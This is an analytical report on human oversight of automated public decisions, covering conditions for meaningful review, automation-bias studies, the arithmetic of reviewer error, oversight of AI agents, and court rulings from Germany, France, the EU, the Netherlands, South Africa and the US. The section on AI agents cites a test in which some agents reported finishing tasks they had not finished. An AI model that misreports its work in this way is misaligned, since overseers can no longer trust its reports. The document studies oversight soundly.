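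Accountability is the easiest role to give a human because it requires only naming someone, but that person may be blamed for failures outside their control. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. According to Crootof and colleagues, its new navigation system let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it, and the notice showing who was steering was too small for them to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then paid to install a modified version of the system on other ships. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and criticises British and EU law for focusing on arrangements that may not achieve their aims. It recommends that legislators match a person's responsibility to what the arrangement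 lets them do.

### Conditions a court could check

Crootof and colleagues want legislators to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just placing a person in it. Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, takes a similar view in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) and notes that a parliamentary human rights committee has rejected mere human presence as a safeguard. He asks what information reaches the person, whether there is time to act, whether the person understands how the system fails, and whether the technology and the organisation allow the person to intervene. Article 36 similarly calls for information and accountability. For an official reviewing a benefits decision, these ideas suggest six conditions.

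| Condition | Question for the court | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could the official see the claimant's file and the system's known errors, as well as its output? | Screen designs, access logs |
| Competence | Could the official recognise a wrong output? | Training records, results on test cases |
| Time | How long did the official have, and how long did the official spend? | Caseloads, time stamps |
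| Authority to disagree | Could the official reach a different decision without a superior's permission? | Written instructions, job descriptions |
| Working means of intervention | Did a refusal actually stop the decision? | System tests, records of past refusals |
| No penalty for using it | Did disagreement bring extra work, a missed target or a bad appraisal? | Forms, performance targets, staff testimony |

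Failure to meet any one of these conditions can make the others useless. Amato's officer had information about her case but limited authority to act on it. The crew of the *McCain* couldn't tell which station was steering the ship, even though they had authority over it. Before two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had misled the American regulator about the planes' automated flight-control system. As a result, the training materials told pilots too little about software they might have to counteract.

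Penalties for disagreeing with the system are the hardest condition to prove, because an agency rarely forbids disagreement in writing. Crick warns that an override gives little assurance if the organisation discourages people from using it. A manager can discourage its use by asking officials for an explanation every time they depart from the system's output but never when they accept it.

### Four hundred cases a day

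Suppose software flags 400 cases a day for one official, who must approve or reject each one in an eight-hour shift. The official has 72 seconds per case, or 58.5 seconds if breaks and meetings take an hour and a half.

Seventy-two seconds may be enough to check that a benefits calculator has copied one figure correctly from a payslip, but it is hardly enough to read a claimant's file and reply, then decide whether a risk score makes sense. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, one official can complete 40 a day, and the agency needs ten officials to review 400 cases a day.

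The average time per case can also mislead. If 380 of the cases are simple and take 30 seconds each, the official finishes them in 3 hours and 10 minutes and has 14.5 minutes for each of the remaining 20. This might be sensible if the official can recognise the difficult cases within 30 seconds. If the software selects them instead, claimants whose difficult cases it misses won't get a real review. The time available is also irrelevant if time stamps show that the official spent six seconds on each case and approved all 400 in 40 minutes.

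A small administrative burden can also change the result, even when officials are allowed to disagree with the system. Suppose an official can approve a case with one click but must fill out a 15-minute form to reject it. Rejecting 20 cases then takes five hours of paperwork, which leaves 27 seconds to examine each of the 400.

A court might also look at how often the official rejects the system's flags. If the official reviews 400 flags a day and 5% are wrong, approving every flag means approving 20 mistaken decisions a day. Zero rejections don't prove a lack of control by themselves, since every flag might have been right. Someone independent would have to recheck a random sample of the approved cases to find out.

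### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Even supporters of meaningful human control admit that the concept is loosely defined. Roff and Moyes (2016) write that it leaves "substantial space" for different opinions about the necessary limits, and ask whether the control should apply to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which people use it. UNIDIR calls the word "meaningful" inherently subjective and adds that some people think human control requires an operator to make every critical decision, while others think reliable design can be enough. An agency that faces penalties for breaking such a rule can fairly complain that it doesn't know what the rule requires.

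UNIDIR replies that law often works with undefined terms. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" without defining the term. In negligence cases, courts ask whether someone took reasonable care, and they work out what that means case by case. Too much precision also causes problems. UNIDIR cites the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who observed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards for meaningful control.

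The comparison with reasonableness works well for benefits decisions, where courts can hear many similar cases and compare agencies' practices. It is weaker where few cases reach court, because precedents do not build up. It also helps little with punishing individuals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that tribunals may struggle to enforce responsibility against people who lacked them.

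A legislature can reduce the uncertainty by combining a general standard with specific presumptions. For example, it could require meaningful review and direct courts to presume there was none if the official spent less than two minutes on a decision to stop a payment. The agency could try to prove otherwise. The two-minute line would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, and officials might leave files open on their screens to meet it. But the agency would know in advance that 400 cases a day is too many.

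### Setting limits in advance for AI agents

Case-by-case approval works badly for an AI agent that takes thousands of small actions. If a person approves each one, the agent saves little work, and if a person reads only a summary afterwards, the harm may already have happened. Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal of a meeting looks reasonable, because the diary is full or the request came late. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, a pattern the research leader would reject on reflection.

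Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person in charge sets out its purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it must weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to a human. Afterwards that person inspects the agent's record, looks for patterns and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues present this as a way to achieve tracking for "distal" reasons, meaning plans, values and commitments that no single action reveals. They also hold the person in charge answerable for the results, with a duty to explain and justify the instructions even when that person is not to blame.

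A benefits agency could let an agent read tax records and write to claimants but deny it the technical ability to stop a payment. The agent would have to pass a case to a caseworker whenever a claimant disputed a figure, and an official would check each week whether its inquiries were concentrated on one district or group. These weekly checks would not protect an individual family from losing its rent money, so a caseworker with enough time to review the case would still have to make any decision to stop a payment.

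Commanders already control some weapons by setting limits beforehand. Article 36 describes munitions that a commander fires over a chosen area. The munitions' sensors then pick out the first object that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A small area and a short search time help the commander predict what the weapon will hit, but a school bus might still match the profile. Article 36 also feared that armed forces would accept ever larger areas and longer times as the technology improved. An agency could loosen an AI agent's limits just as gradually, especially if the agent seemed to be doing well.

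Anticipatory oversight also depends on instructions that the agent reliably follows and records that a person can trust. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents in which some reported finishing a task when the underlying system showed they had not. An agency would therefore need logs that the agent can't write or edit. Baum and colleagues accept that current technology may not meet their conditions for high-risk uses, and say that organisations should postpone deployment until it does.

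## Does human oversight catch machine errors?

An official can have the case file, the time and the authority to reject a machine's output and still not notice that it is wrong. Researchers have tested how often people notice such errors, mostly with doctors but also with recruiters, bankers and civil servants. Reviewers catch some errors, miss others and introduce new ones, in some settings more than they correct.

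### What oversight policies assume

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, including statutes, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, meaning those made about a person without meaningful human involvement. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's output, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All 41 assume that people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Green found that the documents rarely cite evidence for this assumption, and that those that mention research usually warn that people rely too much on software.

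The research Green collected suggests that people sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes too little. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green reports one encouraging real-world case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

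Green's more serious objection is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt, because officials can answer any criticism of the software by pointing to the person who checks it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The case shows how officials can use this excuse, but Green has no comparison that could show whether Detroit would have rejected the system if nobody had promised human review.

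### Doctors with an AI adviser

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans in two rounds, one with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and one without, in random order with a 14-day break between them.

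Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. In 833 of the 8,000 assisted readings, the AI corrected a clinician who had been wrong without it. In another 132, it misled a clinician who had been right, which accounted for 45.5% of the 290 errors in the assisted readings.

That percentage is easy to misread unless it is compared with the clinicians' results without the AI, when they made about 1,020 errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper by the founder of a compliance consultancy, cites it as an example of the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias failing in practice. But in the published breakdown, the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still reached the right answer in two-thirds of those. When the AI was right, they ended up with a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The AI alone would have scored about 91%, so the combination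 beat both the software and the average clinician.

The clinicians were well placed to catch the AI's mistakes. They could see the scan and the patient's history for themselves, the screen showed how confident the AI was, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. Even so, none of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them. A court should therefore give little weight to an official's sincere testimony that the software never affects their judgement.

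Large language models can mislead trained people too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors received advice from a model. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among those given error-free advice and 73.3% among those given some flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups received AI advice, the trial measures the effect of flawed advice but can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

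### Is a person plus a machine better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

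The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One research team whose work Vaccaro and colleagues discuss found both patterns with software that was 73% accurate. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the software, which was still worse than the software alone. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the software. A likely explanation is that people who are worse than the software at a task are also worse at recognising its mistakes.

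This is a problem for laws that require oversight, since agencies often buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff. AI has also improved much since these experiments and now outperforms people at more tasks. But the pattern has exceptions. In the knee study, clinicians without specialist training scored 79% alone, well below the AI, and still reached 95.5% with its help.

Some experts instead trust the machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient that the AI did not have, or both. The patient information improved their performance, but the predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's reading and their own as if they were independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these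 mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

### Prejudice in following advice

People may also accept or reject advice depending on whom it harms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. They showed no automation bias and treated an algorithm's prediction much as they treated a human expert's. But when the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

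The third experiment, with civil servants, took place after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and did not show this selective pattern. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade as officials forget the scandal.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether overseers stop software from discriminating. The researchers, working for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of real applicants, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task. Some worked alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that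 ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Working alone, they had favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic one they favoured men. They chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when its grades for the applicants were two steps apart. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and find that people overrode the software partly to suit their own preferences. The reviewers therefore let through some of the machine's discrimination and added some of their own.

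### How review can increase the number of errors

Human review can add more errors than it removes. In an invented example, a benefits agency's software proposes to stop 10,000 payments and is wrong in 500 cases. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, leaving 300. They also wrongly overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct proposals, which adds 285 errors. The total is 585, or 85 more than without review.

The outcome depends on the base rate, meaning how often the software is wrong before anyone checks it. The same reviewers produce these results with worse and better software:

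| Software errors in 10,000 cases | Errors caught (40%) | Correct proposals overturned (3%) | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

These reviewers reduce errors only if the software is wrong more than about 7% of the time. At a 5% error rate, they would have to catch 57% of the errors, or wrongly overturn no more than 2.1% of correct proposals, to break even. Reviewers as good as the clinicians in the knee study would cut the 500 errors to about 230. If an agency improves its software without retesting its reviewers, reviews that once reduced errors may start to add them.

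However, it may be wrong to count all errors equally. In the example, the number of people who wrongly lose their payments falls from 500 to 300. The 285 new errors are payments that continue when they should legally stop. A legislature could reasonably accept more errors overall if fewer families wrongly lose their rent money. It could also require human review only for decisions that go against the claimant.

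### What makes reviewers better or worse

Independent information seems to help most. The radiologists in Agarwal's study benefited from facts that the AI lacked, and the knee clinicians could check the scan. A caseworker who sees only a risk score has nothing to compare it with, but one who can phone the employer may find that the income figure is wrong.

Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions with an algorithm when they had to record a preliminary judgement before seeing its suggestion. This takes longer, and agencies usually buy software to save time. In the knee study, the AI cut the average reading time from 14 seconds to 9.4. The senior specialists hardly sped up, while the clinicians without specialist training went from 16.1 seconds to 8.9. If managers respond to such savings by raising caseloads, reviewers can no longer slow down for a doubtful case. *Check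 the box!*, a 2023 study of software that preselects job applicants, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the software's suggestions.

Training is less effective than many policies assume. It can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviews. The doctors misled by the language model had all been trained in AI. Explanations of the output don't reliably help either. In a trial with hospital clinicians from 13 American states, systematically biased AI made diagnoses less accurate, and image-based explanations of its output did not prevent the harm (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, JAMA, 2023).

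Explanations may work better when people also learn how their cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.3 above it, though the margin of error includes zero. No study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a benefits office, where an official may never hear what happened to a family after its payment stopped, and the lack of an appeal doesn't show that the decision was right.

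Incentives can weaken human oversight. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A caseworker who is appraised on how much money they recover has a similar reason not to check carefully for false debts.

Another option is to hide the machine's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a middle range of AI scores in which the software misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and estimated that withholding those scores would cut automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by recombining the two rounds of their experiment, without a new test on clinicians. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, found that withholding doubtful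 output helps when the person is better than the software, but that showing everything works better when the software is better. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), a survey of existing reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing whether they worked.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to justify in writing why the software suits the task and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would first test ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would do the job. The agency would publish its case, which would need approval from an elected body or through a public comment process. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city council approval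 for surveillance technology. If the evidence is missing, people would by default continue to decide without the algorithm.

That default is hard to defend in every setting. Human decisions can also be inconsistent and biased, and Green does not require the existing process to pass the same test. A fairer rule would require comparing officials alone, software alone, and officials with software on the same cases.

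Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies limit terms of office, demand reasons and let courts review decisions rather than rely on finding trustworthy rulers, and Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. In a benefits office, a second official might recheck a random sample of approvals, and reviewers might rotate so that nobody grows too used to one system. The EDPS lists institutionalised distrust among its practical approaches to oversight, alongside auditing, sampling and feedback from the people affected. Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that they will find more errors, because two officials who look at the same misleading score may make the same mistake. The second official should therefore decide before seeing the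 score or the first official's conclusion.

A regulator also has to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. A checklist records whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. It takes few resources, but an agency can meet every item while its reviewers miss most errors. In an experiment, overseers review real or realistic cases, and the tester counts how many bad outputs they detect and how often they override correctly. This takes more resources, requires people who can run such studies, and may have to be repeated when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also point out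 that some failures have no agreed definition, since experts measure fairness in several ways that cannot all be satisfied at once.

The work needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors depends partly on how rare the errors are. To estimate a catch rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points, an agency needs about 90 cases in which it knows the software was wrong. If the software errs 5% of the time, the agency would have to recheck about 1,800 ordinary files to find that many. Planting known errors in the reviewers' queue takes less work, but people may look harder when errors are common, so a test with many planted errors could make the reviewers seem better than they are.

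### What a legislator may infer

Human reviewers can help catch machine errors, as the knee clinicians showed by avoiding many of the AI's mistakes, but the evidence doesn't support a law that treats a trained reviewer's presence as proof of protection. A legislator could reasonably require an agency to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch and the share of correct results they wrongly overturn, both before it starts using a system and after any major change. Green advises fixing software, or no longer using it, if it makes so many mistakes that only constant overrides make it tolerable.

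Laboratory results may not carry over to a real office. Participants in an experiment usually judge a few dozen or a few hundred cases with known answers, and their mistakes have no serious consequences for others. An official who works with the same system for years may learn its weaknesses or stop looking for them. Most of these experiments also concern a single prediction or recommendation. Supervising an AI agent that takes hundreds of linked actions is a different task, and a good score on risk assessments is weak evidence that someone can do it.

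Dignity and accountability are reasons to involve a human reviewer even if that person catches few mistakes, so error rates alone can't determine whether to require one. A statute that relies on those reasons should still include a separate way to find errors, such as independent checks on a sample of decisions.

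## What limits do constitutions place on handing public power to machines?

A constitution is harder to undo than New York's short-lived duty of human review. But none of the constitutions and rights treaties in the cases below contains a general rule that a person must make public decisions, so judges have had to rely on older principles about elections, private life, equality and who may hold office.

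### Elections that citizens can check

In the 2005 German federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The voter pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper, a small display confirmed the entry, and the machine stored the vote on a memory module. At the end of the day, the machine added up the votes and could print the totals, but it kept no paper copy of individual votes. A federal institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

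Two citizens challenged the election and won on the main point in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). The judges derived the principle that elections must be public from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. Every essential step of an election must be open to public examination unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. When computers record and count the votes, citizens must be able to check those steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

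A message on the display does not meet this standard, because it comes from the same machine the voter wants to check. Official testing doesn't meet it either, and publishing the source code would add little, since only specialists can evaluate the tests or the code. The judges also reasoned that one faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

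The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ministry's regulation on voting machines and found the use of the Nedap computers unconstitutional. It let the 2005 election result stand because nothing suggested that any machine had malfunctioned, and it gave more weight to preserving an elected parliament than to the violation. It also left the underlying statute in place, holding that Parliament had itself decided, as it must, whether to allow voting machines and on what basic conditions. Electronic voting remained permissible, and a machine could comply by printing a record that the voter checks and the polling station keeps for a recount. Even so, 2005 was the last federal election at which machines could replace paper ballots, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*.

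This ruling sets a stricter standard for a public computer system than any other described here. Its reasoning is hard to apply to a benefits office because the judges tied the standard to elections, when a people hands power to its representatives. The judgment does not require a welfare agency's risk score to make sense to every citizen.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to make solely automated decisions in more circumstances. Opponents of the bill argued that officials would give up judging individual cases. They also argued that if the software learned from data and changed its own rules, officials would not know which rules they had applied.

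The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), the council that can review French bills before they become law, upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC. In its view the government had not surrendered its rule-making power, because the software could only apply criteria that the body responsible for it had fixed in advance. The council also relied on a set of safeguards:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person concerned can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics.
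- If the agency cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it cannot use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.
- The person can appeal within the administration, and whoever decides that appeal must not rely exclusively on the algorithm.
- A court hearing a further challenge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

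Some of this rested on earlier legislation. According to *France* (2026), a survey of French law on automated administration, a 2016 statute treats public algorithms as administrative documents, so anyone can request the rules behind them.

The council then added that the responsible body must understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and intelligibly how the algorithm handled a particular person's case. An agency therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

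This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. It would not cover a model that engineers train on old cases and then freeze, because that model does not revise its rules while in use. Nor would it cover a model that proposes changes for officials to validate. Either could still fail the duty to explain if nobody can tell a claimant why she scored 0.83. The larger gap is that the conditions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. An agency can avoid them by adding an official to the process, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think the official would make much difference.

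Four years later, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, set a similar limit through different reasoning. An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU court. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU court tested the scheme against the rights to private life, data protection and non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

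The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They were also concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the employee who has to check the match has no basis for doing so, and the passenger cannot contest it in court.

The judgment describes that employee's work in unusual detail. The employee must review every match individually, by non-automated means, and may pass it to the police only if there is reasonable suspicion. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria. The unit must keep records of each review, and the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. At the administrative stage, a passenger need not be told the criteria but must be able to understand how they work well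 enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs operate, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

These requirements come close to an enforceable duty, with a testable standard, compulsory records and a court that can see everything. But the software produced a "fairly substantial" number of false matches in 2018 and 2019. Whether the system is appropriate therefore depends essentially on the human reviewers' check working properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The judges did not require anyone to measure how many false matches the reviewers catch. Their ban on self-learning systems also depends partly on one word in one directive, and a legislature drafting a different scheme could leave that word out.

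### Secret scores and automated refusals

Dutch courts may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a human rights treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights therefore serves many of the purposes that a constitution serves elsewhere. Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation used it to challenge Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a fraud-detection system separate from the childcare benefits model.

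SyRI allowed the social affairs ministry to combine files from tax, benefits, immigration and municipal bodies. The law listed 17 categories of data, which were so broad that the judges found it hard to imagine personal data outside them. The software awarded points for each risk indicator and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold. After an analyst checked for obvious mistakes, the ministry could file a risk report on the person and keep it for two years. No law required anyone to tell that person. The ministry had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

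The government kept the indicators and the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It also withheld them from the judges, which largely decided the case. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that linking files could be a legitimate response. But the right to private life requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion, and the judges could not verify that balance. They could not confirm the government's description of the model as a simple decision tree, or tell whether the model associated suspicion with poverty or an immigrant background. The analyst's check did not make the scheme lawful, because how analysts made the final selection was also secret. No independent body examined beforehand whether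 a project needed all the files it combined.

The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. The most useful part of the ruling for claimants is that the state's secrecy counted against the state. The claimants did not have to prove that the model discriminated, which they could hardly have done without seeing it. But the court also stated that risk profiling does not in itself breach the Convention, and it declined to decide whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under data protection law. A ministry that published its indicators, validated them and submitted each project to independent review might well win a similar case.

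Publishing the rules would not have saved South Africa's system for screening applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The country introduced the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It is now worth 370 rand (about $23) a month. Regulations made in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the result of automated checks as final. The checks compared applicants' details with government databases and looked for income in their bank accounts. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Appeals were also online only.

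In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government put the target group at about 18.3 million people. He attributes the fall to the new application process, but the 2022 regulations also lowered the income limit, which probably caused some of it.

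The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the process in the High Court in July 2023. The constitution obliges the state to widen access to social assistance over time, and they argued that the process arbitrarily denied it to millions of entitled people. In January 2025 the court agreed. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security, and it declared several regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. In Gaffley's reading, automated decisions are still not inherently unlawful in South Africa, but the state must monitor them against constitutional standards.

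The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for hearing in late August 2026. An appeal ordinarily suspends a South African court's order, so the 2025 ruling gave applicants no immediate relief. The case still shows why courts and scholars should look beyond opaque machine learning. Anyone can understand the rule that "any deposit is income", but the High Court objected to what the process did to poor people.

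### Three structural arguments in the United States

American claimants who lose a benefit usually rely on due process, the right to notice and a fair hearing. Lawyers have also asked whether the structure of the federal constitution stops agencies from handing decisions to software at all. *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Volokh, 2023) distinguishes three reasons a transfer of power might be wrong. Congress may be unable to give the power away, the recipient may be unfit to hold it, or someone may use it unjustly in a particular case. The structural arguments concern the first two reasons, and due process concerns the third.

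The nondelegation argument starts from Article I, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress can let an agency make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The argument also assumes that software which generates binding rules is exercising this delegated power, and that no statute has given the software an adequate principle to follow. Both assumptions are weak. An agency that adopts a program's output as its own rule is arguably still the rule-maker, and Congress can easily supply an intelligible principle. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only one year, 1935.

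Volokh finds that the Supreme Court has upheld delegations to private parties at least four times, and that the doctrine depends on how much power Congress gave away, regardless of who received it. He therefore disputes some judges' belief that private bodies can never receive such power, which might suggest that software can't either. What American lawyers call major questions may offer a more promising argument for limits. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates these questions, and suggests that people should likewise keep the most consequential decisions about AI for themselves. But an agency that decided a major question under a vague statute would face the same legal problem whether or not it used software.

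The Appointments Clause seems a bigger obstacle to automation. It requires the president, a court or a head of department to appoint every "officer of the United States", with the Senate's consent for the senior ones. Anyone who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing post is an officer. A program that makes the final decision on thousands of benefit claims, year after year, seems to exercise that kind of authority continuously. Nobody can appoint a program, just as nobody can appoint a corporation. If those premises hold, no federal program may make the final decision on a claim. The easiest premise to challenge is that the program exercises authority at all, because the agency could describe it as a tool that an officer uses.

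A related argument relies on Article II, which vests executive power in the president, who acts through officers answerable to him. On this view, software cannot decide whom to pay or prosecute, because those decisions are part of executing the law and software is neither the president nor an officer. In a 2015 case about the rail company Amtrak, Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas reasoned similarly that private bodies cannot regulate because the constitution vests no federal power in them. Yet this doctrine is usually meant to keep the executive branch under the president's control, and a program that follows its settings exactly may do that better than a civil servant who might refuse an order on grounds of conscience. The argument therefore offers little protection against the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a ruler replaces reluctant officials with obedient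 machines.

### Why an official's signature may be enough

All three structural arguments can fail if a properly appointed official signs the result. Under these doctrines, courts consider who holds legal authority over a decision and pay little attention to how much thought that person gave it. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges had too much unreviewable power for the way they had been appointed. It remedied this by letting the head of the patent office review their decisions, without requiring review of any particular one.

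*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) went further in practice. A private company calculates the figures behind a charge that funds telephone subsidies, and the federal communications regulator approves the resulting rate. If the regulator does nothing for 14 days, the rate counts as approved. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the regulator kept the final say. American courts have also been reluctant to ask officials how they reached a decision since a 1941 ruling on the agriculture secretary.

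An official who approves 400 automated refusals in 40 minutes could therefore satisfy the Appointments Clause without meaningfully controlling any of them. The claimant's complaint about that official belongs under due process, which also has practical advantages for her. Volokh points out that due process binds the states as well as the federal government and can lead to damages, whereas the federal structural doctrines do neither. Its application to the states matters because state agencies ran the systems that went wrong in Arkansas, Colorado and Michigan.

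In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that machine learning fits comfortably within existing doctrine, even when it does much of the decision-making. To build such a system, officials must state its goal mathematically, for example as minimising the number of wrong payments. That is more precise than many principles courts have accepted from Congress, such as regulating in the public interest. Software also has no business interests of its own, so the main objection to letting companies regulate their competitors does not apply to it. Because officials choose the system, set its goal and can switch it off, Coglianese and Lehr regard it as closer to a measuring instrument than to a new holder of power.

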